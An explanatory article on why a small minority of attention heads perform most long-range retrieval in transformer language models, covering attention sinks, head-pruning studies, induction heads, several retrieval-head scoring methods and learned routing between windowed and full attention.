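# Why a few attention heads do most of the long-range retrieval in transformers

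## Attention heads, local reading and global retrieval

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They draw on earlier tokens through attention heads, small units that each read some of the earlier text and pass on a weighted mix of its contents. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads. After training, most heads work mainly with nearby tokens, while a small minority do most of the retrieval from far back in the text. Estimates of that minority's size vary a good deal with the method of measurement.

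### What one head computes

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add updates to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at a position is the running sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

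Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. A name that appeared 50,000 tokens ago can therefore affect the next word only if one head, or several heads in successive layers, carries information about it forward.

A head starts from the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query works like a search term, the key like the label that search terms match against, and the value is the content the head passes on. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$, and the head's output $o_i$, are

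$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and the weights of one position add up to 1. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without the division by its square root, long keys would produce large scores, for which the softmax has almost no gradient to train on. The sums stop at $i$ because a language model must not use later positions.

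All heads in a layer run in parallel. Textbooks usually stack their results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix $W_O$ and adding the outputs, so $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \sum_h o_i^{(h)}$. The sum makes it easy to define ablation, also called masking, which means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. To ablate a head, researchers set its term to zero.

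The heads in a layer have the same structure and differ only in the values in their weight matrices. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, and the largest model in that family has 16,128.

### A toy example

Suppose a model reads twelve tokens, a start marker followed by *Mara has the key. Doors are locked. So ask*. The likely next word is *Mara*. Here are invented attention weights for two heads at the last token, *ask*.

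| Position | Token | Local head | Retrieving head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Mara | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 3 | has | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | the | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | key | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 6 | . | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | Doors | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | are | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 9 | locked | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | . | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 11 | So | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 12 | ask | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

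Suppose "local" means the four most recent tokens, from *locked* to *ask*. The first head has 0.80 of its attention weight on those tokens. The second has 0.04 on them and 0.70 on a token ten places back. If the second head's value and output matrices preserve the identity of that earlier token, the head's update raises the probability of *Mara*.

A local head is one that works almost as well when it can read only recent tokens. Global retrieval means fetching information from beyond that local window. The window's size is a convention, so it has to be stated. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) uses 64 tokens when counting where attention falls inside short passages and 8,192 when testing retrieval from long documents.

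### Attention sinks

Both heads in the table put some weight on the start marker, even though it has no bearing on the answer. The softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head that finds no good match must still put its weight somewhere. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that trained models put this spare attention on the first few tokens, whatever they are, and calls these tokens attention sinks. Sinks form most easily on the first tokens because every later position can read them.

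A sink works because attending to it changes little. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. A head with nearly all its attention weight on that token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

There is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule is the cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes two GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax. In one, an extra 1 in the denominator allowed the weights to add up to less than 1. The first token received 46% of all attention in the standard model and 4% in the other. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved a related result for a simple task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model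 that does this with vanishing error must put almost all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. Any weight on ordinary tokens would add their values to an output that should be zero, and the model can't shrink those values because it needs them to compute the average when the trigger appears. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. Attention without the normalisation can solve the task without a sink.

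*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why sinks are useful. Each round of attention blends the vectors of different tokens, and over many layers and long contexts, too much blending would make them hard to tell apart. Heads that rest on a sink slow this down. In small models trained for the paper, sinks were almost absent when training texts were 128 tokens long and became common with longer ones.

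The same work describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that activates strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mainly to the first token, so it looks inactive on most text. A head that retrieves distant facts may also attend mainly to the first token until a question requires one, in which case its average attention is a poor measure of its role in retrieval. Heavy attention to the first token is common, with 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B model giving it more than 0.8 of their attention on average.

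Oskin measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, another open model, directed their attention in 2,048-token passages from novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks. Of the remainder, 52.5% went to tokens within 64 positions of the current one and 18.4% to content words further back. Most of the rest went to distant function words. Distant content was the largest single category for 490 heads, but most heads spread their attention thinly over many categories. Only a few heads, in the middle and later layers, attended to distant words in a way that helped to predict the next word, so attention to distant words is not enough to show retrieval.

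### Windows, the KV cache and the needle test

A model generates one token at a time, appending each to the text before it runs again. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in every layer with each token and takes up a lot of memory for long texts. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, so 32 query heads in groups of four need eight sets instead of 32. But if one head in a group needs distant tokens, the cache has to keep them for the whole group.

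Another way to save memory is to restrict which tokens a head can read. Full attention lets a head read every earlier token, while sliding-window attention limits it to a fixed number of the most recent ones, so its cache stops growing once the window is full.

Limiting attention to a window of four tokens in the toy text makes the softmax divide by a smaller total, so the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1. The local head hardly changes, because its four weights rise by only a quarter and keep their proportions. The retrieving head's weight on each of the four tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.25, so it adds an even blend of irrelevant words at full strength. If the window also keeps the start marker, the retrieving head puts 0.79 of its weight there and adds almost nothing, so it does no harm, though it still fails to find *Mara*.

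Real models behave similarly. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with only the last 1,024 tokens in the cache. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content. The size of the effect depends on the model. In Falcon-7B, keeping only the last 2,048 tokens raised perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

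Keeping the sink lets the model predict text fluently again, but the model still can't use anything that has left the window. Perplexity can hide this loss because it averages over all tokens, most of which are predictable from nearby text. Researchers therefore use the needle test, in which they hide one fact in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. Oskin, for example, planted a seven-digit code in a long document and asked for it by name. On RULER, a set of thirteen long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.9 with full attention over 128,000 tokens and 14.8 with only a recent window. One weakness of needle tests is that the question usually repeats a word next to the hidden fact. When the question described the item instead of naming it, success in every model Oskin measured fell from 95% with the fact near the end of the text to between 0 and 16% with it 32,000 and 128,000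 tokens away.

A head also needs a way to distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones. Most current models use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates pairs of query and key dimensions by an angle proportional to position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Some pairs complete a full rotation every few tokens and can separate neighbouring tokens, while pairs that take thousands of tokens separate only broad regions of a text.

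### The pruning studies of 2019

The idea that a transformer relies mostly on a few of its attention heads is older than long-context models. In 2019, two groups removed heads from trained transformers and measured the loss.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, which processes the source sentence. They attached a gate to each head, added a penalty for open gates and continued training. On an English–Russian news benchmark, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the full model scored about 30. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25. The remaining heads had recognisable functions. Some attended to the adjacent token, some linked verbs with their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended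 to the rarest words in the sentence.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without retraining them. When they removed the 96 encoder heads of a larger translation model one at a time, only eight made a statistically significant difference, and in four of those cases the translations improved. Many layers still worked with a single head, but reducing one layer that connects the translation to the source sentence to a single head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

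Being able to remove a head doesn't show that it does nothing, since another head may do the same job. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole network, performance held until about 20% were gone from the translation model and 40% from BERT, a model for classifying and comparing texts, and then dropped sharply. Voita's group could remove far more, partly because the remaining encoder heads kept training and some took over the functions of the removed heads.

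Neither study concerns long-range retrieval. The sentences in Voita and colleagues' data averaged 24 tokens for news and eight for subtitles, so every head could read the whole text and there was little distinction between near and distant tokens. The method and one observation about training still apply to long-range retrieval. Michel and colleagues found that heads were about equally important during the first two passes over the data, but that from the tenth pass onwards a large group of them was unimportant.

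### Induction heads

Pruning identifies heads that matter but does not explain how they work. The first detailed account of a head that retrieves information by content came from work on small language models. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed them through the training of 34 models. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

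This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains *Mara Quill* and later *Mara* again.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about it forward. The residual stream at *Quill* now also records that the preceding token was *Mara*.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the second *Mara* and its keys from those records. The query matches the key at *Quill*, so the head attends there, and its value and output matrices raise the probability of *Quill* as the next token.

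A standard one-layer model cannot make this match because it depends on the token before *Quill*, not on *Quill* itself. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, and one-layer models then gained the ability. If an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

Olsson and colleagues call an attention head an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and its output makes that token more likely. In small models without feed-forward networks, ablating these heads removed almost all of the improvement in prediction that comes from more context. They did not ablate heads in their large models, where they observed only that the heads and the improvement appeared together early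 in training. Their main measure compared prediction at the 50th token of a text with prediction at the 500th, a short distance by present standards.

In 2024 researchers used a copying test to identify retrieval heads in long-context models. In 2025 others trained switches between short and full attention and found that a small group of "heavy-hitter" heads used full attention for a large share of tokens. The attention formula does not set these heads apart in advance. The heads in a layer share one design, start from random numbers and train on the same text towards the same goal. This raises the question of why so few of them end up retrieving from far back in the text.

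## Scoring heads by what they attend to and copy

To explain why only a few heads retrieve, researchers first need to identify those heads. Most of their methods, or detectors, give each head a retrieval score that measures how often or how strongly it attends to the distant text needed for the answer. Detectors differ in which tokens' attention they count, what qualifies as a hit, and whether they measure what the head adds to the model's output. These choices considerably change the resulting list of heads.

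### The copying test

Most later work starts from the detector that Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024; ICLR 2025). The detector builds on the needle test. The needle is unrelated to the surrounding text, and the group checked by hand that the model could not answer the question from memory, so a correct answer has to come from the needle.

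While the model writes its answer, the detector looks at each head at every step. A head copies a token if two conditions hold:

1. The token that the model generates occurs in the needle.
2. The token with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and is the same as the generated token.

If $N$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

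$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap N|}{|N|}$$

Suppose the needle is *Mara left her brass key under Tom's old garden bench*, with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly. The table follows one invented head through the ten steps.

| Generated token | Token with the head's largest weight | Copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | Mara, in the needle | yes |
| left | start marker | no |
| her | her, in an unrelated sentence | no |
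| brass | brass, in the needle | yes |
| key | key, in the needle | yes |
| under | key, in the needle | no |
| Tom's | Tom's, in the needle | yes |
| old | old, in the needle | yes |
| garden | garden, in the needle | yes |
| bench | start marker | no |

The head copies six of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.6. At *her* it attends to the right word in the wrong place, and at *under* it attends to the wrong word inside the needle, so neither step counts.

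Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model. They placed three needles, each with its own question, at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. A head with an average above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head. In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5), about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Between 45 and 73% scored zero, and the rest copied something but stayed below the threshold. The share of retrieval heads was similar in models of quite different sizes.

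Heads with the same average score can behave differently. The head in the table would average 0.12 if it scored 0.6 in 120 of the 600 tests and 0 in the rest. A head that copied one or two of the ten tokens in every test could have the same average. To distinguish them, the group also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token, which would be 0.2 for the first head and 1 for the second. In a version of Llama-2-7B with its context extended to 80,000 tokens, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, and in Yi-6B-200K 36 did. The copying heads also change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 238 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B copied at least once, but only about 13 did so at a typical step.

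A head that scores zero may still take part in retrieval, because the test uses a strict definition of copying. Only the largest attention weight counts, so a head with 0.45 of its attention on the start marker and 0.40 on the right word in the needle gets no credit for that step. A head that locates the passage while the model is still reading the question gets no credit for that either, because scoring starts with the answer. A head that reads *Eiffel Tower* and helps the model write *Paris* also gets no credit.

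A head can also pass the test even if its output didn't cause what the model wrote, because the test records only where the head attends and what the model writes.

### Adding up attention weight

A simpler kind of score adds up all the attention weight that lands on the target text, so the target no longer has to win the largest weight. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, use such a score to set up RTPurbo, a system that gives most heads only a short window. They insert the same needle near the beginning and at the end of one long web document and run the model over it once. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the positions of the first and second copy, head $h$ scores

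$$R_h = \frac{1}{|N_2|} \sum_{t \in N_2} \sum_{j \in N_1} a^{(h)}_{tj},$$

where $a^{(h)}_{tj}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$. With a ten-token needle, a head that puts half its attention on the first copy from six of the later tokens, and none from the other four, scores 0.3.

This test takes little compute because it needs no question and no generated answer. It measures whether a head can find an earlier copy of the current text, which is a narrower ability than question answering. The inner sum covers the whole first copy, so an induction head, which attends to the token after the earlier match, scores as well as a head that attends to the match itself. Zhou and colleagues use a single document because they report that the ranking hardly depends on the input. They then keep the top 15% of heads as retrieval heads, a percentage their system fixes regardless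 of the scores.

### Attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that copying from an artificial needle is a poor model of how language models find information in practice, where the relevant passage may be a paraphrase and the rest of the text may resemble it. Their detector, QRHead, measures attention from the question to the passages that bear on it. For a question $q$ and the set $D^*$ of tokens in the relevant passages, a head's score is

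$$\text{QR}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} a^{(h)}_{tj},$$

averaged over a set of examples. The group used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. The method needs to know which passages are relevant but does not need the answers.

They then used the selected heads to search the text. The model read the full text and the question, and they scored each passage by the average attention it got from those heads. To remove attention that a passage gets regardless of the question, they ran the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracted the new scores from the original ones. The model then answered using only the highest-scoring passages.

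When 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B scored the passages, the top ten contained 91.8% of the relevant ones on LongMemEval, compared with 85.3% when all heads contributed. Answering from the selected passages instead of the full text improved results by more than 10% on both LongMemEval and CLIPPER, a benchmark of claims about whole books, even though the group had chosen the heads on LongMemEval. Some of this gain has little to do with the heads. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 28.1 with the full text to 48.6 with ten passages chosen by the heads, but keyword search already reached 44.9, so most of that model's improvement came from giving it less to read.

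The heads can also re-rank documents, which means reordering the results of an initial search. On BEIR, a collection of search tasks, the selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.7, compared with 48.5 for all its heads together and 38.4 for the original keyword ranking. With the 70B model, asking it to write out a ranking in small batches scored 51.9, while reading its attention scored 50.1.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores attention heads in models that take images as well as text. Each head's score is its attention under the real question minus its attention under an uninformative one, and the top 5% of heads by this score are called retrieval heads.

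### Attention to the right passage and to the wrong ones

A head can attend strongly to the relevant passage and even more strongly to an irrelevant one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score each head by how well it separates the two. Let $s_h(d)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays to document $d$ from the question, $d^+$ the relevant document and $D^-$ the set of distractors. The score, called CoRe, is

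$$\text{CoRe}(h) = \frac{\exp(s_h(d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s_h(d^+)/\tau) + \sum_{d \in D^-} \exp(s_h(d)/\tau)} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the contrastive score reacts to small differences in attention. Suppose there is one distractor and $\tau = 0.1$, the value used for Llama. Head A puts 0.30 of its attention on the relevant document and 0.50 on the distractor, while head B puts 0.20 on the relevant document and 0.02 on the distractor. Head A has the higher query-focused score, 0.30 to 0.20, but its contrastive score is 0.12, compared with 0.86 for head B.

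The group scored heads on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with one relevant passage and 49 distractors that a search engine had ranked highly for it. The group kept the top eight heads, less than 1% of the total. When Llama-3.1-8B re-ranked 40 documents per query on BEIR, the contrastive heads averaged 52.1, the query-focused heads 51.3, and all heads 50.2. Heads chosen by the needle test averaged 50.0, so on this task they were no better than using every head.

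The averages are close, but the gap widens when distractors are hard to tell from the right answer. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, Llama scored 82.3 with contrastive heads and 74.6 with query-focused ones. Both scored below the first search engine's original ranking, which scored 86.7. The results also depend on how the contrast is calculated. When Tran and colleagues divided attention to the relevant document by attention to the distractors, the average for Qwen3-4B fell from 52.4 to 18.0, because a head that barely attends to the distractors gets a very high ratio even if it also attends little to the relevant document.

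### Scoring what a head writes

All these scores use a head's attention weights but not the vector it adds to the residual stream. Two heads with identical attention weights can add quite different vectors because their value and output matrices differ. This may not matter much when the answer is a word from the source, since a head that attends to the word usually copies it. It matters more when the answer shares no words with the text the head attends to.

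Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure the head's output directly. The last step of a language model compares the final residual-stream vector with a stored vector $u_y$ for each possible token $y$. The result is the token's logit, its raw score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the correct token's logit can be calculated separately for every position $j$ that it reads:

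$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(a_{tj}\, W_O v_j\right).$$

Their method, LOCOS, adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts those from the rest of the text, scaled down to the length of the needle. In a text of $T$ tokens, the score at one answer token is

$$\sum_{j \in N} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|N|}{T-|N|} \sum_{j \notin N} \phi_j ,$$

and a head's final score is the average over the answer tokens in tests that the model passed.

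In the paper's example, the model must give the name *Yuki*, which it has to work out from a mention of the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on *Eiffel Tower* but contributes about zero towards *Yuki*. A second head puts only 0.08 there but contributes 1.3, which is possible if earlier layers have already carried information about Yuki to that position. An attention score ranks the first head higher, while LOCOS ranks the second higher. Suppose the needle has 20 tokens and contributes the 1.3, and the other 2,000 tokens contribute 10 in total. LOCOS scales the 10 by 20/2,000 to get 0.1, then subtracts that from 1.3 to give a score of 1.2. A head that favours *Yuki* equally from every position would score zero.

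To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads and measured the damage on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions avoid the wording of the needle, using fairly short texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They disabled each head by replacing its query with its average query, so that the query no longer depended on the text. Before any heads were disabled, Qwen3-8B had a ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 0.401. Disabling the top five LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.321, and disabling 50 lowered it to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads from Wu and colleagues' copying test lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Running the copying test on NoLiMa itself didn't identify more important heads. Disabling 50 of those heads lowered the score to 0.337, and disabling the top five raised it slightly, to 0.428.

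The comparison changes two things, since LOCOS both drops the copying rule and adds the head's output. A control separates their effects by keeping the needle-minus-rest formula but replacing $\phi$ with plain attention weights. Disabling the control's top 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, so more than half of the improvement over the copying test on the same data came from dropping the copying rule, and the rest came from adding the output. LOCOS also did more damage than the control in two other models, and the methods were about equal in two more. The control did more damage in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left a score of 0.118, against 0.369 for LOCOS. LOCOS was more dependable over the six models, since disabling 50 heads brought scores near zero in five and to about 0.1 in the sixth.

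The group also disabled the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which contribute strongly to the correct token too, but from outside the needle. This had no more effect than disabling random heads. The group used this to answer the objection that the result is circular because removing heads that push towards the right answer is bound to make it less likely. Disabling the top heads left performance on simple arithmetic and questions about well-known facts close to normal, so these heads are not needed for every kind of answer.

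The advantage was less consistent on tasks that were not used to choose the heads. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model tracks objects through a long story. But disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the twelve model-task pairs. On MuSiQue, disabling the copying heads did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

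LOCOS counts only what a head adds directly to the final logit, so it can give a low score to a middle-layer head that retrieves the fact for later layers to use. This may be part of the reason LOCOS heads in several models cluster in late layers. Checks with other methods found the same late cluster in the models tested, so this limitation can't explain all of the clustering.

### How far the lists disagree

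Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each have 1,024 heads, so overlaps are easy to compare between the two models. The table shows how many heads two lists share in their top 8, 32 or 64.

| Lists compared | Model | Top 8 | Top 32 | Top 64 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, query-focused | Llama | – | 8 | 32 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Copying, contrastive | Llama | 0 | 16 | 30 | Tran and colleagues |
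| Query-focused, contrastive | Llama | 3 | 27 | 53 | Tran and colleagues |
| Copying, contrastive | Mistral | 2 | 19 | 35 | Tran and colleagues |
| Query-focused, contrastive | Mistral | 2 | 25 | 48 | Tran and colleagues |
| Expected by chance | either | 0.06 | 1 | 4 | |

In Llama, the contrastive and copying detectors find overlapping groups of heads but rank them differently. Their top eight lists have no heads in common, while their top 32 lists share 16, when chance would give one. The ranking matters in practice because re-ranking with Llama on Natural Questions worked best with only four contrastive heads and got worse as lower-ranked ones were added.

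Even two versions of the needle test can pick out different heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random five-character passphrase in texts of up to 8,192 tokens and used a quick version of the copying test. This version checks only whether a head's largest attention weight, at the point where the answer begins, falls anywhere in the needle. At the usual threshold of 0.1, 4.1% of heads passed in Llama-2-7B, 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B. Bayram then compared this with a stricter score, computed by feeding the model the correct answer and measuring attention from the answer tokens back to the needle. The lists of heads selected by the two methods shared 22% of their heads in Qwen and 47% in OLMo.

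Those percentages are Jaccard indices, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In Qwen, 59 heads passed, and for two lists of that length, 22% corresponds to about 21 shared heads, or a little over a third of each list. For lists of 87 in OLMo, 47% corresponds to about 56 shared heads, or nearly two thirds. A later run gave 14% in Qwen, which is lower, and 36% in Mistral.

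Most of the disagreement between detectors comes from what they measure, and sampling noise explains little of it. When Tran and colleagues repeated their selection in Llama with fresh questions, they got, on average, 7.3 of the same eight heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that read images. Two halves of the same data agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. The lists typically shared 84 heads when the images changed, 55 when the kind of question changed, and 49 when the score counted attention from different tokens.

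The top-ranked heads can differ almost completely between criteria. *Gaze Heads* (2026) compares three published criteria in Qwen3-VL-8B, another image-reading model, and finds that any two top-ten lists share at most one head. When the lists are extended to 100 heads, each pair shares between 26 and 43, compared with about nine expected by chance, and only 13 heads appear on all three.

Researchers disagree on whether to score heads by attention from the question or from the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that attention from the question finds more useful heads. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, found the reverse in four models that draw a box around an object described in words. They disabled the top 20 heads under each combination of scoring choices. Disabling heads chosen by attention from the answer tokens did much more damage than disabling those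 chosen by attention from the prompt. It made little difference whether the score used the largest weight or the sum.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Ranking passages depends on matching them to a question, whereas writing the coordinates of a box depends on reading a location while generating the answer. *PeekKV* (2026) offers some support by reporting that the most important heads change between reading a prompt and generating the answer, even for a single input. If so, each kind of score may be accurate for a different stage.

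### Reading a list of retrieval heads

A list of a model's retrieval heads depends on the test and cutoff used to produce it, and means little without them. Bayram's count for OLMo-2-7B ranged from 81 to 95 across runs that used different text lengths. A list is also most reliable for the task used to produce it. Contrastive heads are a good choice for ranking documents, and copying heads for studying how a model repeats a fact word for word, but neither result shows that the same heads perform best on the other task.

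Researchers chose some of the small numbers in this literature in advance, such as eight heads, the top 5% and the top 15%, so these numbers don't measure how concentrated retrieval is. The scores are better evidence because they could have come out differently. This is true of Wu and colleagues' finding that about half to three quarters of heads never copy a needle token, and of the finding that four heads rank documents better than a larger set.

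A head left off the list may still matter for retrieval. In Mistral-7B, Bayram disabled part of each head in half of the list and, as a control, the same part of an equal number of unlisted heads. When the list came from the quick test, the control cut accuracy on the needle test to 0.585, which suggests that the list had left out heads the model needed. When the list came from the stricter score, the control had no effect, while disabling the same part of half the listed heads removed retrieval completely.

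A high rank also does not show that a head is important by itself. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, which replaces a head's activity and measures how the answer changes. That ranking shared only two of its top ten heads with LOCOS in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, although disabling the LOCOS heads as a group ended retrieval in Qwen. They recommend treating the list as a set of heads that work together. A claim about retrieval heads is better supported when it holds for lists from two different detectors, as Bayram's main result did in both models where he tried this.

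## Letting training decide which heads need the full context

A retrieval score describes where a head attends, but a researcher still has to pick the cutoff. Another approach lets each head use either the whole text or only the most recent tokens, adds a small penalty for using the whole text, and lets training determine the split. Luo, Zhang and Yan (2025) did this in *Learning When Not to Attend Globally* with a method they call All-or-Here Attention. In their trained models, a few heads still used full attention for most tokens, while most heads had nearly stopped using it. They call the heads that kept using it "heavy-hitter" heads, a term unrelated to heavy-hitter tokens, which receive a lot of attention.

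### A switch for every head at every token

All-or-Here Attention adds a router to each layer, a small weight matrix with one column $r_j$ for each head $j$. At token $i$, with vector $x_i$, the router computes a score and turns it into a switch setting:

$$s_{ij} = \sigma(x_i \cdot r_j), \qquad g_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{ij} > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps 0 to 0.5, so the switch is on exactly when the product $x_i \cdot r_j$ is positive. A product of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60 and full attention, and a product of −1.2 gives 0.23 and the window. The router uses only the current token's vector, so the decision comes before the head has compared its query with any key. With a window of $w$ tokens, the head's result is

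$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} g_{ij}\,\text{Attn}(1, \dots, i) & \text{if } g_{ij} = 1 \\ (1-g_{ij})\,\text{Attn}(i-w+1, \dots, i) & \text{if } g_{ij} = 0. \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts weights by following gradients, and a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, because a small change in the score usually changes nothing. Luo and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator. The model computes its output with the hard setting, but when the training software works backwards from the error $\mathcal{L}$, it treats the switch as if it simply passed the score along:

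$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_{ij}} .$$

The factors $g_{ij}$ and $1-g_{ij}$ equal 1 on whichever path runs, so they don't change the output and only carry this gradient. If the code follows the formula literally, the signal is crude, because no update compares the two paths directly. At a token with full attention, the score rises if a larger output from that path would have lowered the error, and at a token with the window, it rises if a smaller output from the window would have lowered it.

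Nothing so far discourages full attention, so the training loss includes a penalty on the average router score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{Lnm} \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_{ij} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the next-token prediction loss, $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the number of tokens and $m$ is the number of heads per layer. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.0003. Every score is below 1, so the penalty stays below 0.0003, and even a tiny average improvement in prediction is enough to outweigh it.

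### Usage at different window sizes

Luo and colleagues started from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model that its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They added the routers and trained all the weights for one more pass through Tulu-v3, the dataset used for the original fine-tuning. They trained a separate model for each of five window sizes and tested each model with the window size used to train it.

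The table gives their scores on six benchmarks: exam questions (MMLU), plausible continuations (HellaSwag), common-sense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and news summaries (MultiNews). Full-attention usage is the share of token-head pairs that used full attention, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Window | Usage | MMLU | HellaSwag | CSQA | GSM8K | MBPP | MultiNews |
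|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 100% | 0.406 | 0.649 | 0.531 | 0.387 | 0.156 | 0.207 |
| 16 | 52.7% | 0.368 | 0.640 | 0.458 | 0.398 | 0.126 | 0.201 |
| 32 | 41.4% | 0.385 | 0.641 | 0.459 | 0.410 | 0.124 | 0.181 |
| 64 | 28.1% | 0.396 | 0.643 | 0.498 | 0.412 | 0.120 | 0.198 |
| 128 | 11.6% | 0.409 | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
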